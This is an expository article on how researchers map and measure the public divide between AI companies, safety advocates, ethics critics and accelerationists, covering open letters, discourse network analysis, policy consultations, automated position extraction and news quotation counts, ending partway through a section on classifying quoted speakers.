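# The Public Divide between the AI Industry and AI Safety Advocates, and How It Is Measured

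## The camps in the AI debate and what a divide between them means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who warn that it could do catastrophic harm compete to shape what the public and lawmakers believe about the technology. This contest became widely visible in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, when two open letters about the dangers of AI made headlines. Researchers, campaigners and media-monitoring firms have since tried to measure it by classifying policy statements, counting quotations in the news, analysing wording, tracing how messages spread between accounts, estimating audiences and surveying opinion. They first have to decide who belongs to which side, which is harder than it seems.

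### Who the camps are

The AI industry consists of the companies that build or sell AI, along with their executives, investors, trade associations and the political groups they fund. Its best-known members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The industry's members do not share a single set of demands. By the end of March 2023, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all publicly acknowledged serious risks and called for regulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), while some prominent technology investors opposed government intervention.

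AI safety advocates work outside company management and press for action against severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Two such groups are the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation. In 2023 the institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its later letter went further, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. More than 50,000 people signed that letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is among the more pessimistic advocates. Kaste (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Soares believes time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

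AI ethics critics stress harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender are two of the most prominent. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) blamed these harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

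Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer, helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that surfaced in 2022. Its members mostly consider the risk of extinction negligible, and they argue that many AI systems competing in a free market would be safer than systems under government control. The investor Marc Andreessen is their best-known ally. Fortune (2023) quoted his warning that regulation could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" and his advice that everyone should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

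The definitions of the camps overlap. Andreessen is an accelerationist and, as an investor in AI companies, also a member of the industry. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the ethics critics' statement with Gebru and Bender, works for an AI company, Hugging Face. A study that gives each person a single label needs a rule for such cases, and two studies with different rules will count different people in each camp.

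### Two letters and their signatories

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Elon Musk signed it, as did two people who ran AI companies: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The heads of the biggest developers did not sign. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted the absence of the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

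By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names before the launch and some of the real signatories had hedged their support. Both problems affect any use of such a list as data on opinion.

Some of the angriest criticism came from people who also wanted AI companies restrained. The letter cited a well-known paper by Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, and all four criticised the letter within days. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute's initials. Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. The institute replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about discrimination,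 misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that work on present harms did not conflict with work on future ones. Within about a week, the dispute had at least three sides, two of which included people employed by AI companies.

The second letter came on 30 May. Its signatories declared in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of three leading labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

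The lab chiefs could have held the same views in March and May, because the two letters put different questions to them. In March the institute called for a halt to one activity that only a handful of companies could carry out. In May the Center for AI Safety sought agreement that a risk was serious, which a chief executive could give while continuing to train models. For measurement, a position is what a speaker supports or opposes on a stated question. Altman and Soares hold similar views on whether advanced AI might kill everyone, but they disagree sharply about whether to build it. Any count of "industry" and "safety" voices based on the first question will put them in the same camp.

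Even sorting signatories into groups can cause errors. The signatory page of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", though all three ran AI companies. A researcher who copied those headings into a dataset would record two of the industry's most powerful executives as scientists.

### Sorting narratives instead of people

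One way round the problem is to classify what people say, regardless of who employs them. Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues did this in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises. They found four narratives, or connected accounts of who is doing what, why, and what should follow, in the debate about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In the existential risk narrative, future systems could escape human control, perhaps causing human extinction. Effective accelerationists argue that AI solves global problems, so its benefits outweigh its risks, which they consider minimal. A third narrative puts immediate societal risks, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access, ahead of speculative ones. The fourth, the balanced risks narrative, is that governments should deal with immediate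 and existential dangers together.

None of the four narratives belongs to the industry. Altman's signature in May 2023 places him in the existential risk narrative, Andreessen speaks for acceleration, and a company that asked for a single, orderly framework covering every kind of danger would fall under balanced risks. Advocates also use more than one narrative. The Future of Life Institute wrote its pause letter about the dangers of ever more powerful systems, then gave an almost perfect example of the balanced risks narrative in the FAQs. Gilardi and his colleagues suggest that commercial, political, social or normative interests may lie behind each narrative. To find out which, a researcher has to look at who is speaking, and so has to sort people again.

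Journalists and commentators have divided the debate less precisely. In June 2023 Fortune identified "at least three extremes": people warning of doomsday, Andreessen, who favors laissez-faire, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a firm critic of the whole AI enterprise. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also listed three, separating fear of far-future risks from alarm about today's chatbots and deepfakes. Accounts from 2025 had fewer camps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) described AI policy as splitting between "accelerationist" and "safetyist" lines, and Kaste's report for NPR, a month earlier, covered tensions in Silicon Valley over "AI Doomers" who want to slow AI development.

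The 2023 maps treat the ethics critics as a separate camp, while the two later maps omit them. The debate may have simplified, but it is just as likely that the later writers cared about a narrower fight over particular bills. A handful of commentaries cannot show which explanation is right. The mapmakers also have stakes in the debate. Justen adapted *A guide to the AI tribes* from a talk for journalists new to the subject, and he discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from Coefficient Giving, which he calls "a major player in this story".

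### The case against two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) make the fullest objection to such maps in *Views on AI aren't binary*, which is chiefly about the quarrel between ethics critics and safety advocates. In the stereotype, ethics critics worry about present injustice, see the causes as social and think the excitement about AI is overblown, while safety advocates worry about extinction, see a technical problem and think the excitement is justified. In a 2024 conference abstract, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas extended the argument to accelerationist and cautious views of AI development.

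Part of their case is descriptive. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether concentrated corporate power is antidemocratic, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Both supposed camps distrust technology companies and back many of the same policies. The camps also don't follow party lines. Justen gives the example of an AI bill that put Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on the same side. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction can help a company, because it makes the product sound powerful, draws investors and recruits, and may steer lawmakers towards rules that only large firms can afford. An executive's warning is therefore weak evidence about which side the executive is on.

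The other part is causal, and more worrying if true. Political scientists call it sorting when separate opinions gather into two fixed bundles. Few people in a sorted debate hold mixed views, so there are few "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on some point and so make it understandable to their own. Stereotypes then go unchallenged, and newcomers adopt a whole bundle at once. Bristow and colleagues fear that the press and social media could make the two-camp story self-fulfilling by overstating the conflict. On this view, a researcher who publishes a chart of "industry versus safety" contributes to the divide it shows.

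Good evidence supports the paper's descriptive claims, and the signatory lists of 2023 add more. Its causal claims rest on research into other conflicts, with climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic as the analogies. The paper does not test whether the two-camp story makes people who work on AI more hostile or more uniform in their opinions, though that effect is plausible.

Someone measuring the divide can accept most of this criticism and still need to sort people into groups. Calculating a camp's share of quotations requires deciding who is in the camp, and a scheme with forty categories would leave most of them nearly empty. The criticism does establish that the groups are hypotheses, which the data may contradict. Bristow and colleagues themselves recommend testing contentious claims empirically where possible.

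In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found two groups based on which answers went together. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and expected that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. The second saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own. This gives some support to the idea of two camps, but the same answers would also correlate if experts ranged smoothly from relaxed to alarmed, with most of them in the middle.

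A stricter check is to label researchers and test whether the labels separate them more than chance would. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from a safety list rather than an ethics list, and labelled each author from their papers combined. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times, keeping the co-author network fixed, and recalculated the separation. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% under random labels, so the two groups were further apart than chance would predict. But 51.0% of authors with two or more papers were "mixed" rather than purely safety or ethics, partly because a single keyword from the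 other list is enough to make an author mixed.

These studies include no comparable test for industry and safety. Researchers could easily add one by moving people who are hard to classify to the other camp and recalculating. Examples include Mitchell and Musk, who signed the pause letter and founded an AI company the same year. If reclassifying three people reverses a finding, it describes those three people rather than the camps.

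### Five things "divide" can mean

Even once the camps are defined, people who say the debate is dividing may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one claim can be useless for another.

People who describe a divide may mean distance between positions. Evidence for that has to come from people who answered the same question, whether in a survey, a government consultation or a vote. In Field's survey, the differences between groups depended heavily on the question. On a scale where 5 is strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, two points below industry respondents at 3.57. But academics, at 3.27, were close to industry, so safety researchers differed from everyone else. And on whether safety work "often slows progress and wastes time", industry respondents disagreed slightly more firmly (1.86) than safety researchers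 did (2.14). The sample is tiny. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and the safety group's nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had seven people.

Groups can also differ in language, which researchers study by comparing the words and frames in each group's texts. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that highlights some causes, responsibilities and remedies over others. Groups that use the same words may still disagree. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase everybody endorses but each speaker defines differently. Counting uses of "AI safety" would therefore suggest a consensus that does not exist. Unfamiliar words can also make a gap look wider than it is. In Field's survey, 63% of experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction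 that powerful AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Some of those experts might accept the idea if it were put in plain words.

A divide can also mean unequal attention, which is measured by counting coverage, quotations or views. Fortune claimed in 2023 that the doomsday camp dominated the public narrative, but gave no count. Gilardi and colleagues found that 46% of news articles about generative AI were negative, but this measure of tone does not show whose views the articles presented. Ethics critics complain that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits. Participants worried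 much more about the immediate harms, and the catastrophe headlines did not reduce that worry. The results answer the complaint as it applies to readers' worries, but front-page space and legislative time are scarcer than worry, and the experiments did not measure either.

Networks are separate to the extent that people work with, follow, fund or sign letters with members of their own camp rather than another. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. That is higher than their rate for safety researchers alone (73.5%) or ethics researchers alone (68.2%), which suggests that the overall figure does not treat links to the many mixed authors as crossing between communities, so it probably overstates the gap. Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other without writing together. Roytburg and Miller have no industry category, so their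 network cannot show whether safety researchers keep apart from companies or work inside them.

The last meaning is mutual hostility, which political scientists call affective polarisation. It can grow even when positions don't change. The evidence for it comes from insults, or from survey questions about how people feel towards the other side. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to find toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones. In communities that exist to support, oppose or argue about AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while toxic posts in the general communities usually targeted an AI system or company.

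Those rates are startling, but Zhang and colleagues chose the hostile communities because they exist for arguing about AI, and several of the largest are about AI-generated art. Most of their users are neither executives nor safety advocates. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), which looked at political discussion more broadly, found notably little polarisation over AI and a large proportion of neutral users. Both results can be right, because the Bluesky study measured stances and interactions while the Reddit study measured rudeness, and Bluesky's users are unusually alike in their politics.

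## Mapping positions from policy statements and consultations

Companies and advocates rarely fill in the same questionnaire, but they do comment on the same bills, answer the same government consultations and talk to the same newspapers. Discourse network analysis turns those statements into something like survey answers. A researcher records who supports or opposes each claim, links the speakers who agree, and looks for groups among them. Political scientists have used the method to study pensions, climate and energy policy, and Leifeld's *Discourse Network Analysis* describes it in full.

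### From statements to groups

The researcher starts by choosing texts, such as newspaper articles, testimony at hearings, press releases or consultation responses. Each source includes different people and organisations. Journalists favour well-resourced organisations that matter to their readers, legislators invite a select group to testify, and some important players issue no press releases.

The researcher then codes the texts by marking each passage where someone takes a position and recording the speaker, the speaker's organisation, the claim, whether the speaker supports or opposes it, and the date. The claims have to be concrete. For a study of German pension reform, Leifeld coded the proposal to tie pensions to the number of children a person has as its own claim, rather than under the broad label "family policies". A researcher studying AI would similarly code "developers must test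 models before release" rather than "safety".

The type of claim a researcher codes can determine in advance how many camps a study finds. If the claims cover a range of policy measures, speakers can agree on one and disagree on another, so three or four groups may emerge. Coding only the arguments for and against a single measure, such as a controversial AI bill, tends to produce two camps, however the wider debate is divided.

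The coded statements go into a table with a row for each speaker and a column for each claim. A plus marks support, a minus marks opposition and a blank means the speaker did not address the claim. A position that a speaker repeats within the same period normally gets one entry, because journalists decide how often to quote people.

The researcher builds two networks from this table. In the agreement network, the strength of the tie between two speakers is the number of claims that both support or both oppose. In the conflict network, it is the number of claims that one supports and the other opposes. The researcher needs both networks because two speakers with no agreement between them may be opponents or may never have discussed the same claim.

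Raw agreement counts make speakers who address many claims look too central. A ministry that takes positions on 27 claims will agree with almost everybody on a few of them, which puts it in the middle of the network and makes the groups around it harder to distinguish. To correct for this, the researcher can divide each pair's number of agreements by the average number of claims the two speakers address. If a company addresses three claims and agrees with the ministry on all of them, the pair scores 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. Two companies that address only those three claims and agree on all of them score 1.

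Finally, an algorithm looks for groups with strong ties inside and weak ties between them. A common one, by Girvan and Newman, repeatedly removes the tie that carries the largest number of shortest paths between speakers, which splits the network where few ties connect its groups. Researchers also tend to hide weak ties when they draw the network, and Leifeld admits that there is no rule of thumb for the cut-off. In the pension debate, a high cut-off produced a diagram of disconnected groups, and the connections between them reappeared as the cut-off was lowered. Some of the empty space between two camps in a published diagram may therefore come from the choice of cut-off.

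With enough data, the method can show a divide opening and closing. Leifeld coded 7,249 newspaper statements by 246 organisations on 68 pension proposals between 1993 and 2001. In 1997 a single coalition of government, parties, unions and employers dominated the debate. The debate then split in two, and by 2001 a coalition around banks and insurers had become dominant, partly because organisations switched sides.

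### A worked example

In an invented example, two companies and two advocates take positions on three claims: that governments should require testing before release, that federal law should override state AI laws, and that developers should have to report serious incidents.

| Speaker | Mandatory testing | Overriding state laws | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | − | + | + |
| Company B | − | + | − |
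| Advocate C | + | − | + |
| Advocate D | + | − | + |

A pair's score is its number of agreements minus its number of disagreements, divided by the number of claims. It ranges from −1 (disagreement on every claim) to 1 (agreement on every claim).

- A and B agree on two claims and disagree on one, so they score (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. C and D agree on everything and score 1. The average within camps is 0.67.
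- A agrees with each advocate only on incident reporting and scores (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33 with both. B disagrees with both advocates on everything and scores −1. The average between camps is −0.67.

The gap between the two averages is 1.33, out of a possible 2.

The gap depends on which claims are included, even when nobody changes their position. Without incident reporting, A and B have identical positions and each opposes every advocate on both remaining claims, so the gap becomes 2, which is complete separation. Dropping mandatory testing instead reduces the gap to 1. Keeping only incident reporting eliminates it, because A sides with the advocates against B.

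The score also depends on the formula. Companies A and B score 0.33 by subtraction but 0.67 if the researcher divides their agreements by the average number of claims they address. A third common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of positions two speakers share by the number of distinct positions that either takes, and gives 0.5. Gaps from two studies are comparable only if both used the same claims and the same formula.

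A researcher could reduce the problem by fixing the list of claims before reading any statements, for example by taking every main provision of a bill. Leifeld thinks a list drawn from theory alone is usually unworkable, because politicians and lobbyists bring up proposals that no academic has thought of, and recommends coding documents in random order and revising the list over several passes. Either way, recalculating the gap with each claim left out in turn takes little work and shows whether the divide depends on a single claim.

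### German studies of topics and venues

Germany adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018, after a public consultation. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone hand-coded 6,421 statements from the debate around the strategy, of which 2,081 came from parliament, 3,762 from the consultation and 578 from two newspapers.

The consultation drew 91 organisations. According to a summary of the results by reframe[Tech], 45 were companies or business groups and only seven were public interest groups, a category that included trade unions. This imbalance partly reflects who hears about a consultation and finds it worth answering. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with the government's outreach and the consultation's design. In Australia, individuals were the largest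 group, at 36%, and firms made up about 24%.

Lemke and colleagues recorded the topic of each statement, using standard categories such as labour, health and civil rights, but not whether the speaker supported or opposed anything. Firms, business groups and scientists clustered around technology and commerce. Business and citizen groups mostly seemed to "talk past one another", and the researchers saw no strong opposition between them.

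The data support the point about talking past one another but can't support the one about opposition. A union that wants AI kept out of hiring and an employers' federation that wants it allowed would both be counted as raising labour, so the network would link them. Leifeld warns that opponents can appear in the same coalition when agreement and disagreement aren't recorded.

The same limitation applies to a finding that sounds encouraging. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023) report in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* that the German debate seemed to converge between 2017 and 2019. They used 1,035 statements, this time coded for topic and type of policy, such as regulation, investment or voluntary action by companies. They compared the newspaper and parliamentary agendas in the year before the strategy and the year after. The two agendas moved closer together, mainly because regulation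 became more prominent in both.

Lemke and colleagues found tentative evidence that people in different venues had begun to discuss the same things, and they treat whether those people agree as a separate question. The divide could still be widening, since two sides have to be discussing the same policy before they can oppose each other on it. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not calculate how often two coders would agree, because the second coder checked the first coder's work instead of coding independently.

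The ranking of topics in the German government's strategy correlated at 0.9 with the ranking in the consultation, compared with 0.77 for newspapers and 0.51 for parliament. The organisations in the consultation were commenting on a government document, under twelve headings that the government had chosen, so they may have followed its agenda rather than set it. The high correlation is therefore not clear evidence of lobbying success, even though business was heavily represented.

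### Belief groups in the European consultation

The European Commission held a consultation in 2020, before drafting the EU's AI Act. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) analysed 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations submitted, leaving out those that failed a language or content filter. Lake used hand-written rules to assign sentences to themes such as innovation, fundamental rights, human oversight and regulatory burden, but only about 9% of sentences matched any rule. The k-means algorithm then sorted the papers into six groups by the themes they stressed, placing each paper in the group whose average mix of themes was closest to its own.

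The groups did not match the divide between industry and civil society. The largest, which concentrated on standards, certification and risk assessment, included papers from companies, universities, business associations, campaign groups and public authorities. Two other groups were more closely associated with one sector. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry-oriented group, which stressed legal certainty and workable compliance. Non-governmental organisations wrote 43.5% of those in the rights-oriented group, and business organisations another 14.5%. The remaining three groups emphasised medical safety, innovation and a mixture of themes, respectively. An organisation's sector was therefore a partial guide to what its paper stressed, but a much weaker one than the usual account of industry against civil society suggests.

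That conclusion is about emphasis, because Lake did not code support and opposition. A company that wanted human oversight to be a light procedural check could be in the same group as a campaign organization that wanted it to be a strict requirement. The cross-sector groups may therefore share a subject more than a position. K-means also returns six groups whenever it is set to six, even if opinion varies smoothly. Lake tried five and got nearly the same structure, which is reassuring, but found the boundaries between groups blurred.

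Lake then compared the groups' papers with the Commission's original policy paper and with the finished law. From the policy paper to the law, similarity fell most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented groups and least for the group concerned with standards and certification. A law consists largely of duties and procedures, so papers about duties and procedures will resemble it whoever wrote them. The smaller drop therefore does not show that the standards group won. Lake makes much the same argument and does not claim to have measured influence.

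Civil society is also divided. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026), a conference paper, reconstructs the arguments of two organisations that were very active on the AI Act. One exemplifies the established digital rights groups, which treat fundamental rights as the most pressing issue. The other exemplifies newer, US-based groups that specialise in AI and want the law to address existential and systemic risks. Fenner expects one view of risk to prevail over the other because civil society has so little room to influence EU policy. Fenner chose the two organisations to illustrate the split, so the paper can't be used to estimate how many groups fall on each side, but it does show that the dispute between ethics critics and safety advocates carried over into lobbying on the AI Act.

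The European and German studies compare industry mainly with people who worry about rights, work and consumers, so they provide little evidence about the distance between industry and AI safety advocates. None of the main themes Lake lists is about catastrophe or loss of human control, and the German public interest groups included unions, a consumer federation and an environmental organisation.

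### Comments to American governments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include, and later published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the full set. The model assigned each response a primary and a secondary worldview from a list of six: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk.

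Industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, but its positions varied. Older suppliers of business technology often presented themselves as responsible AI advocates, while the big AI labs, internet platforms and venture capital firms leaned accelerationist. Almost no one in industry argued for safety in the sense of preventing catastrophe, with the notable exception of Anthropic.

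One exception can change the result a lot when the sample is small. Suppose the worked example also included a company E that sided with the advocates on all three claims. If the researcher labeled E "industry" because of what it sells, the average within camps would fall from 0.67 to 0, the average between camps would rise to −0.11, and the gap would shrink from 1.33 to 0.11. An algorithm that ignored the labels would put E with the advocates and find two clear groups. Anthropic's real positions are more mixed than E's.

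The classification also has problems. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the worldview about 85% of the time, but this only measures consistency, and two models following the same instructions could easily make the same mistake. For example, the instructions list "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and national security hawks, although safety advocates mean containing an AI system and hawks mean containing a rival country. Carvão and colleagues did tell the model to look beyond key phrases.

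How they sort organisations is a bigger worry. They put all trade associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, under civil society, together with private individuals, universities and large companies outside the technology sector. They still report a wide gap between industry and civil society, and the true gap is probably wider, because some of industry's own lobbyists are counted as civil society.

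Gemini also discarded 485 comments for lacking constructive policy input, including one that read AI "has no place in the future of America". This filter is reasonable for collecting policy ideas, but it removes some of the people whose views are furthest from the companies' views. Carvão and colleagues describe the responses as a representative snapshot of American opinion, but people who write to the White House about AI are self-selected.

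Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, filtered much more heavily, reducing 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to 2,664. Most of the comments they dropped were short, and individuals had written about 80% of the short comments. They coded the evidence each comment cited, rather than its position. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against the suspicion that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though companies have other ways to reach an agency.

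For some consultations, the government doesn't publish enough to map respondents' positions. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 responses to its draft, with academia, business and civil society each contributing at least a quarter. To protect respondents' privacy, it summarised the responses without saying who wrote what. Researchers could code the submissions that some respondents published themselves, but that sample would include only organisations willing to make their positions public.

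### Extracting positions automatically

Hand-coding thousands of statements is slow, and the AI debate produces more text than any team can read. *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data* (Angst, Müller and Walker, 2025) tests how much of this coding can be automated, using a debate about transport in Zürich.

The researchers began with 1.9 million Swiss newspaper articles, kept those about Zürich and split them into about a million paragraphs. One program picked out the paragraphs on sustainable transport, keyword rules identified the topic, and another program found the organisations. A language model then classified each organisation as supporting or opposing the main claim on that topic, such as lower speed limits. The researchers replaced the organisation's name with "Organization X" so that the model would rely on the paragraph and not on prior information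 about, say, the Green Party.

The model was mediocre at classifying single statements, with an F1 score of 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases), and it did worse on opposition than on support. Angst and colleagues then pooled all the model's judgements of an organisation's view of a claim over periods of one to eight years and kept the most common one. The scores rose to around 0.9 when measured against human coding pooled in the same way. Pooling works because newspapers report the same organisation's view many times and organisations seldom change their position on transport.

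This method is harder to apply to AI. A four-year window would cover almost the entire public debate since ChatGPT, and a company that reversed its position halfway through would appear to have held only one. Angst and colleagues suggest shorter windows for new policy fields, but these would require more statements per month. Pooling statements also cancels only random errors. If a model consistently overlooks opposition, more data will not help, and the camps will look closer than they are. The test used a small model that the team could run on university computers. Current models should do considerably better on single statements, but a researcher still needs a hand-coded sample to find out how much better, and on which kinds of statement.

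Language models can also group looser writing, such as essays and social media posts, where people seldom support or oppose a specific measure. An analyst might start with a few dozen well-known accounts, add the accounts they follow, have a model summarise each person's views on AI, and cluster the summaries. This can separate people who usually share a label. For instance, some people who expect catastrophe by default want a moratorium, while others think good institutions and technical safeguards can make development safe. However, the results depend heavily on the starting list, and models sometimes misread jokes as sincere opinions, which can reverse the position assigned to someone. These clusters are more useful for suggesting which groups to test than for measuring how far apart they are.

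### Strategy, silence and trade associations

Organisations write formal submissions to persuade, so they choose which measures to mention and how firmly to oppose them, knowing that officials, journalists and competitors may read the result. Some influential groups prefer to work in private and barely appear in the record. Submissions may also have little effect on policy. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A map of submissions is therefore good evidence of what organisations were willing to defend in public, but it shows little about what they would settle for or what they achieved.

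Silence can distort the scores even when everyone is honest. Suppose company B in the worked example still opposes incident reporting but decides not to mention it. Many researchers would then score each pair only on the claims that both have addressed. A and B would now agree perfectly, and the gap between the camps would rise from 1.33 to 1.67, making industry look more united than it is. Scoring B's silence as zero would also be wrong, because it would treat B as neutral. The safest course is to report how many claims each pair has in common and to treat scores based on only one or two of them as guesses.

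Company B might also say nothing about incident reporting itself and leave the subject to its trade association, which can oppose the measure without naming any member. If the researcher assigns the association's position to all its members, company A gets a minus for a measure it supports. If the researcher leaves the association out, the table omits its opposition. It makes more sense to give the association its own row, label it as industry and list its members alongside, so that readers can see which companies took no position themselves but belong to an association that did.

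## Counting who is quoted in news coverage

Quotation analysis measures how often journalists quote each speaker, a factor that researchers who map positions try to exclude. A researcher takes a sample of news articles, extracts the quotations, identifies who said each one and compares the groups those speakers belong to. The result is each group's share of voice, which is its proportion of the speakers or quotations in the sample.

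### From articles to shares

A researcher first needs a rule for what counts as an article about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) included only articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) studied a New York Times sample that included a report on a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social network, against an anti-hate research group. Including such stories tends to raise industry's share of the people quoted, because a technology company is a party to the dispute and its people are likely to appear.

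The next step is extracting the quotations. A direct quotation reproduces the speaker's words inside quotation marks, while an indirect one paraphrases them, as in "the minister said she would oppose the bill". Journalists paraphrase far more than they quote verbatim. In the dataset built for *Multi-Layer Ranking with Large Language Models for News Source Recommendation* (2024), a project to help journalists find experts, 81% of quotations were indirect, 11% were direct and 7% mixed the two. A program that looked only for quotation marks would miss about four-fifths of these quotations.

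*The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that counts how many men and women seven Canadian news outlets quote. To find paraphrases, the system looks for a reporting verb such as "said" and treats the clause that depends on it as the quotation. Language models can also extract quotations, given instructions and a few examples. Columbia University's Tow Center tested seven of them on 20 articles about the war in Afghanistan, in which researchers had marked every quotation by hand. The two best reached an F1 score of 94%, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so extraction is probably no longer the weakest step.

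The researcher then attaches each quotation to a speaker and merges the different versions of a name. "Sam Altman", "Altman", "OpenAI's chief executive" and "he" can all refer to the same person, and a program that misses this will count him as several industry speakers. Some statements are not attributed to an individual. In one passage that Barakat criticises, the Times reported that "civil society groups and academics" were warning about the effects of competition with China, without naming any of them. A count of named people would omit that passage and so understate how often critics' arguments appear, though it would correctly show that no individual critic was quoted.

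Finally, coders assign each speaker to a sector, and the researcher checks whether they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because coders who guess will often match by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

When two coders disagree about 10% of speakers, their alpha depends on how the speakers are split between sectors. If the speakers are split evenly between two sectors, guessing would produce disagreement half the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. If nine in ten speakers come from industry, guessing in those proportions would produce disagreement only 18% of the time, and alpha is 0.44. Vicsek and colleagues' three coders generally scored above 0.80, which indicates good consistency.

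### Speakers who fit two groups

The best-documented problem is how to classify academics with company ties. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched major news outlets for the names, including variants, of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in each of Britain and the United States. The roughly 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. A coder who classified people by their university email addresses would label all of those mentions "academic".

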